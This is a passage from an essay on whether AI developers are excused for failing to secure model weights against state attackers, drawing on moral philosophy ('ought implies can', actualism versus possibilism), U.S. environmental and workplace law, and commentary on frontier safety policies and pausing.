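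Vranas agrees with the student that the duty has expired, but thinks the student still deserves blame for the earlier choice and deserves to fail the course. Similarly, the man on the plane did wrong at 8:30, when he still had a duty to avoid anything that would make him miss the wedding.

Unlike the student who wasted an evening, developers did not make SL5 impossible for themselves, since nobody knew how to build all of it. But nobody forced them to create something that needed SL5. A warehouse owner who cannot store explosives safely has no excuse for storing them badly and should refuse the delivery.

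The most serious objection to the developers' defence is that the relevant duty may be conditional, requiring a company to protect the model if it has it. A company breaches this duty only by having the model without protecting it, so it can comply either by protecting the model or by not having it. The defence shows at most that the company cannot protect the model. The company can still comply by not training the model or by deleting the weights before anyone steals them, so "ought implies can" does not excuse it for failing to.

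Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy imposed this kind of duty for the attackers it covered, through its rules on deleting weights and halting training. Painter describes the same idea as the core of these policies, saying that a company whose safeguards aren't ready halts until they are.

A company that accepts this rule for criminals therefore can't reject it for states just because states are harder to stop. It could argue instead that theft by a state would do little harm, which is the risk explanation again, or that giving up the model would do more harm than the theft.

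### If less careful companies would carry on

People who think that giving up the model would do more harm usually argue that less careful companies would take the lead. Painter describes developers who believe that dangerous models are already widely available and that their own inaction might increase the risk. Holden Karnofsky gave a similar reason for opposing Anthropic pausing alone.

This may be a good reason, but the company is now arguing that it should not pause, rather than that it cannot stop states. "Ought implies can" does not support this new claim, so the company has to compare the consequences of pausing with those of not pausing.

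Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of a rival with equally weak security. If the leader pauses before training its next model, a state that wants such a model can steal it from the rival about six months later. The pause also gives up whatever good the more careful company would have done by staying in front. If the rival is two years behind, the pause delays the theft by two years, so the case against pausing alone is strongest when the race is close.

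Theft also weakens the case for careful companies staying ahead, as Stein-Perlman argued about models that speed up AI research. A careful company that leaves its weights exposed may lose its lead to a state instead of a competitor.

#### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have long disputed whether people's duties depend on what they would actually do later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Holly Goldman introduced the standard example in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used a version of it in 1986. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. The professor could agree and then review it, but would agree and never get round to it.

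A developer deciding whether to train a dangerous model faces a similar choice, leaving rivals aside for the moment.

| Outcome | The professor | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Agrees and reviews the paper, and the student gets a first-rate job offer | Trains the model and protects it |
| Second best | Declines, and the student gets a second-rate offer with someone else's help | Does not train the model |
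| Worst | Agrees but never reviews it, and the student gets no offer | Trains the model and leaves it exposed |

Actualists think the professor should decline, because agreeing would in fact lead to the worst outcome. Possibilists think the professor should agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing the professor could do.

If a company could protect its model but would not, actualists would tell it not to train the model, while possibilists would tell it to train the model and protect it. But if the company cannot protect the model, the best outcome is unavailable, and both would tell it not to train. On this ranking, being unable to stop states is a reason to give up the model, which is the opposite of what the developers' defence concludes.

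To avoid that conclusion, the company has to change the ranking. It could argue that, given its rivals, not training would be worse than training a model and leaving it exposed. Whether that is true depends on how much harm a theft would do and how much good the company does by continuing to compete.

Woodard explains in *What's wrong with possibilism* that actualists and possibilists both take other people's likely behaviour into account. They disagree only about whether to do the same for the agent's own likely behaviour. Both views therefore let a company consider what its rivals are likely to do, and someone who thinks a company should pause regardless of what its rivals do needs a different theory.

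One candidate is rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if people generally followed them. On this view, a company might have to pause because a general pause would be best, even though its rivals won't pause. But Woodard points out that the leading versions include exceptions for when the stakes are very high. A company could claim an exception if pausing alone would lead to disaster, but it would need evidence for this.

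#### Predicting one's own behaviour

A company's leaders might also predict that they would drop a promise to pause as soon as it became expensive, and conclude that they may as well not make it. This is actualist reasoning, and possibilists object that it lets people escape duties just by being disposed to behave badly. Actualists reply that possibilism can tell people to take a step that would lead to catastrophe. If the professor would agree to write the review but never write it, and the student would be ruined without one, it seems wrong to insist that the professor agree.

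In the passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter say that Professor Procrastinate ought to say no, and also ought to say yes and then write. These duties conflict, but the professor can still avoid doing wrong by saying yes and then writing. The reason for saying no was that the professor would not write, and that would no longer be true.

A company's leaders have similar control over their own promise. If they predict that they will break it, they can make that prediction false by keeping it. They can't do this with a prediction about competitors, so "our rivals would carry on" is a better excuse than "we would never have kept to it".

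But a company's present leaders may not control what it does in five years. Goldman came to think that people are able to do something later, in the sense that matters, only if wanting it now would lead them to do it. A company whose next chief executive could cancel a pause may lack that ability. Its current leaders could still make a pause harder to cancel, for example by giving an outside body a veto.

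### What an excuse leaves unchanged

"Ought implies can" limits people's duties but doesn't reduce any risk. A town that cannot afford a flood wall may have no duty to build one, but the river will still flood. Similarly, a company's inability to stop states may excuse a narrower standard, but it isn't evidence that states would gain little from the weights or would keep them from spreading.

The harder an attacker is to stop, the stronger a company's excuse for leaving that attacker out of its security standard, and the more likely the attacker is to succeed if it tries to steal the model. The overall risk may still be small if the attacker has no interest in the model or would do nothing harmful with it, but the company needs separate evidence for that.

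American law includes both standards based on risk and standards limited by feasibility. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air quality standards that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001) that the EPA may not consider the cost of meeting these standards when it sets them. The EPA has to work out how much of a pollutant the public can tolerate, subtract a margin for safety, and set the limit there.

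According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Upholds EPA Standard-Setting Under the Clean Air Act*, industry objected that a strict limit might close whole industries and damage the health of people who lost their livelihoods. The argument against a lone pause likewise rests on the harm that too much caution can do. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a strict limit could cause such harm but found that Congress had dealt with it elsewhere in the law. States consider what is feasible when they decide which polluters must cut their emissions. The 1970 version of the law also let the EPA waive a deadline if the necessary controls were unavailable and the polluter's operation was essential to public health or welfare.

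The government therefore lists an area as "nonattainment" even when everyone accepts its reasons for missing the standard. Officials give residents those reasons without claiming that the air is clean.

Limits on toxic substances at work follow a different rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires them to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible". The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Textile Mfrs. Inst. v. Donovan* (1981) concerned cotton dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis. At least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, or one in twelve, had its most disabling form. The industry wanted the regulator to show that the benefits of its new limit bore a reasonable relationship to the costs, which the regulator put at $656.5 million.

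The justices refused, holding that "feasible" means "capable of being done" and that Congress had already put workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable. Mills had four years to comply fully and had to provide respirators in the meantime.

A feasibility rule can therefore be demanding. Applied to model weights, it would have excused a company for lacking SL5 in 2025, but it might not have excused one for lacking SL4 just because SL4 would slow research. The comparison has limits, because the regulator also had to find that the mills could afford the new limit, and Anthropic's policy applied only to Anthropic. The law applied to the whole industry, so a mill that paid for better ventilation didn't have to worry that other American mills would ignore the rule.

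Under either law, people can tell what a limit means. An air quality standard describes air that is safe to breathe, while a workplace limit describes the best protection employers can achieve, and some workers may still fall ill. A rule presented as a health standard but based partly on cost would mislead people about the remaining danger. In *Whitman*, the challengers speculated that the EPA was secretly considering costs, and the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that proof of this would be grounds for throwing out the standard.

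### Stating both judgments

In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Stein-Perlman argued that being assured of safety would require SL5, but that even a company that cared about safety shouldn't adopt SL5 unilaterally, partly because less safe companies would rush ahead. Stein-Perlman thought SL3 was appropriate for the models of the time, because criminals might otherwise steal the weights and publish them.

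Stein-Perlman did not take the case against acting alone to mean that theft by states was harmless. In a footnote, Stein-Perlman warned that weights stolen by more sophisticated attackers could spread, and added that the companies avoid discussing this danger. The position would be more useful with an estimate of how much risk remains at SL3. Stein-Perlman said only that current models in the hands of extremists would raise biological risk "somewhat", and that future models would be much more dangerous.

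Stein-Perlman thought that if SL5 is too costly, a company should admit the problem, try to coordinate, have much better security than its competitors, and prepare to prove it. These steps resemble what Vranas calls compensatory obligations. If a robber takes a debtor's money ten minutes before a loan is due, the debtor no longer has a duty to repay it on time, but must repay it as soon as possible, perhaps with interest. Similarly, a company that can't keep states out may have a duty to warn the public and try to fix the problem.

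Some philosophers separate two kinds of "ought". Timmerman defends hybridism, in which people morally ought to do the best they can, but what they practically ought to do depends partly on their failings and may be a lesser wrong that prevents a greater one. Anthropic's 2026 policy similarly sets one standard for the industry and a weaker one for Anthropic, although Anthropic attributes the weaker standard to its competitors' likely behaviour rather than its own failings.

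### Why such commitments are hard to write

A company making a firm promise about state attackers would have to say when the promise applies, what it requires and what happens if competitors don't follow. In February 2025, Painter saw difficulties with all three.

The promise would apply once a model became dangerous enough, so the company needs tests that can show a model is still below that point. METR had tried to write AI research tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, but the models of the time already did about as well as people did in the first two hours. Painter expected that companies would find it harder to argue that a model was safe because it had failed a test, and would instead have to show that they could control a model that might be dangerous.

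The promise's requirements are just as uncertain. Painter said that people disagree about how far, if at all, a company can keep a state out, or for how long. A company may never be able to keep a promise to stop states, but almost any improvement would fulfil a promise to make theft harder for them.

Painter thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because someone else had. The escape clause in METR's original proposal would require a company in this situation to call for the state to intervene. Painter said companies still had to work out the details, including what would count as calling for intervention and what they would have to tell the public. When a UK government representative asked what a company should request, Painter mentioned legislation or emergency action but did not recommend a particular measure.

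Painter mainly wanted companies not to keep pretending to manage a risk they no longer managed. If several companies said openly that they were crossing lines they wished everyone would respect, governments might know how to solve the problem. Painter therefore welcomed Google's statement that its framework depended on others doing the same.

A promise that a company can't yet keep may still change what it can do. In Painter's experience, leaders often treat security as optional until a policy makes it a possible obstacle to the next model, and then they hire more people for it. Companies that promised only what they could already achieve would lose that incentive. But a company also has less reason to hire if it expects to use the escape clause instead of being held to its promise.
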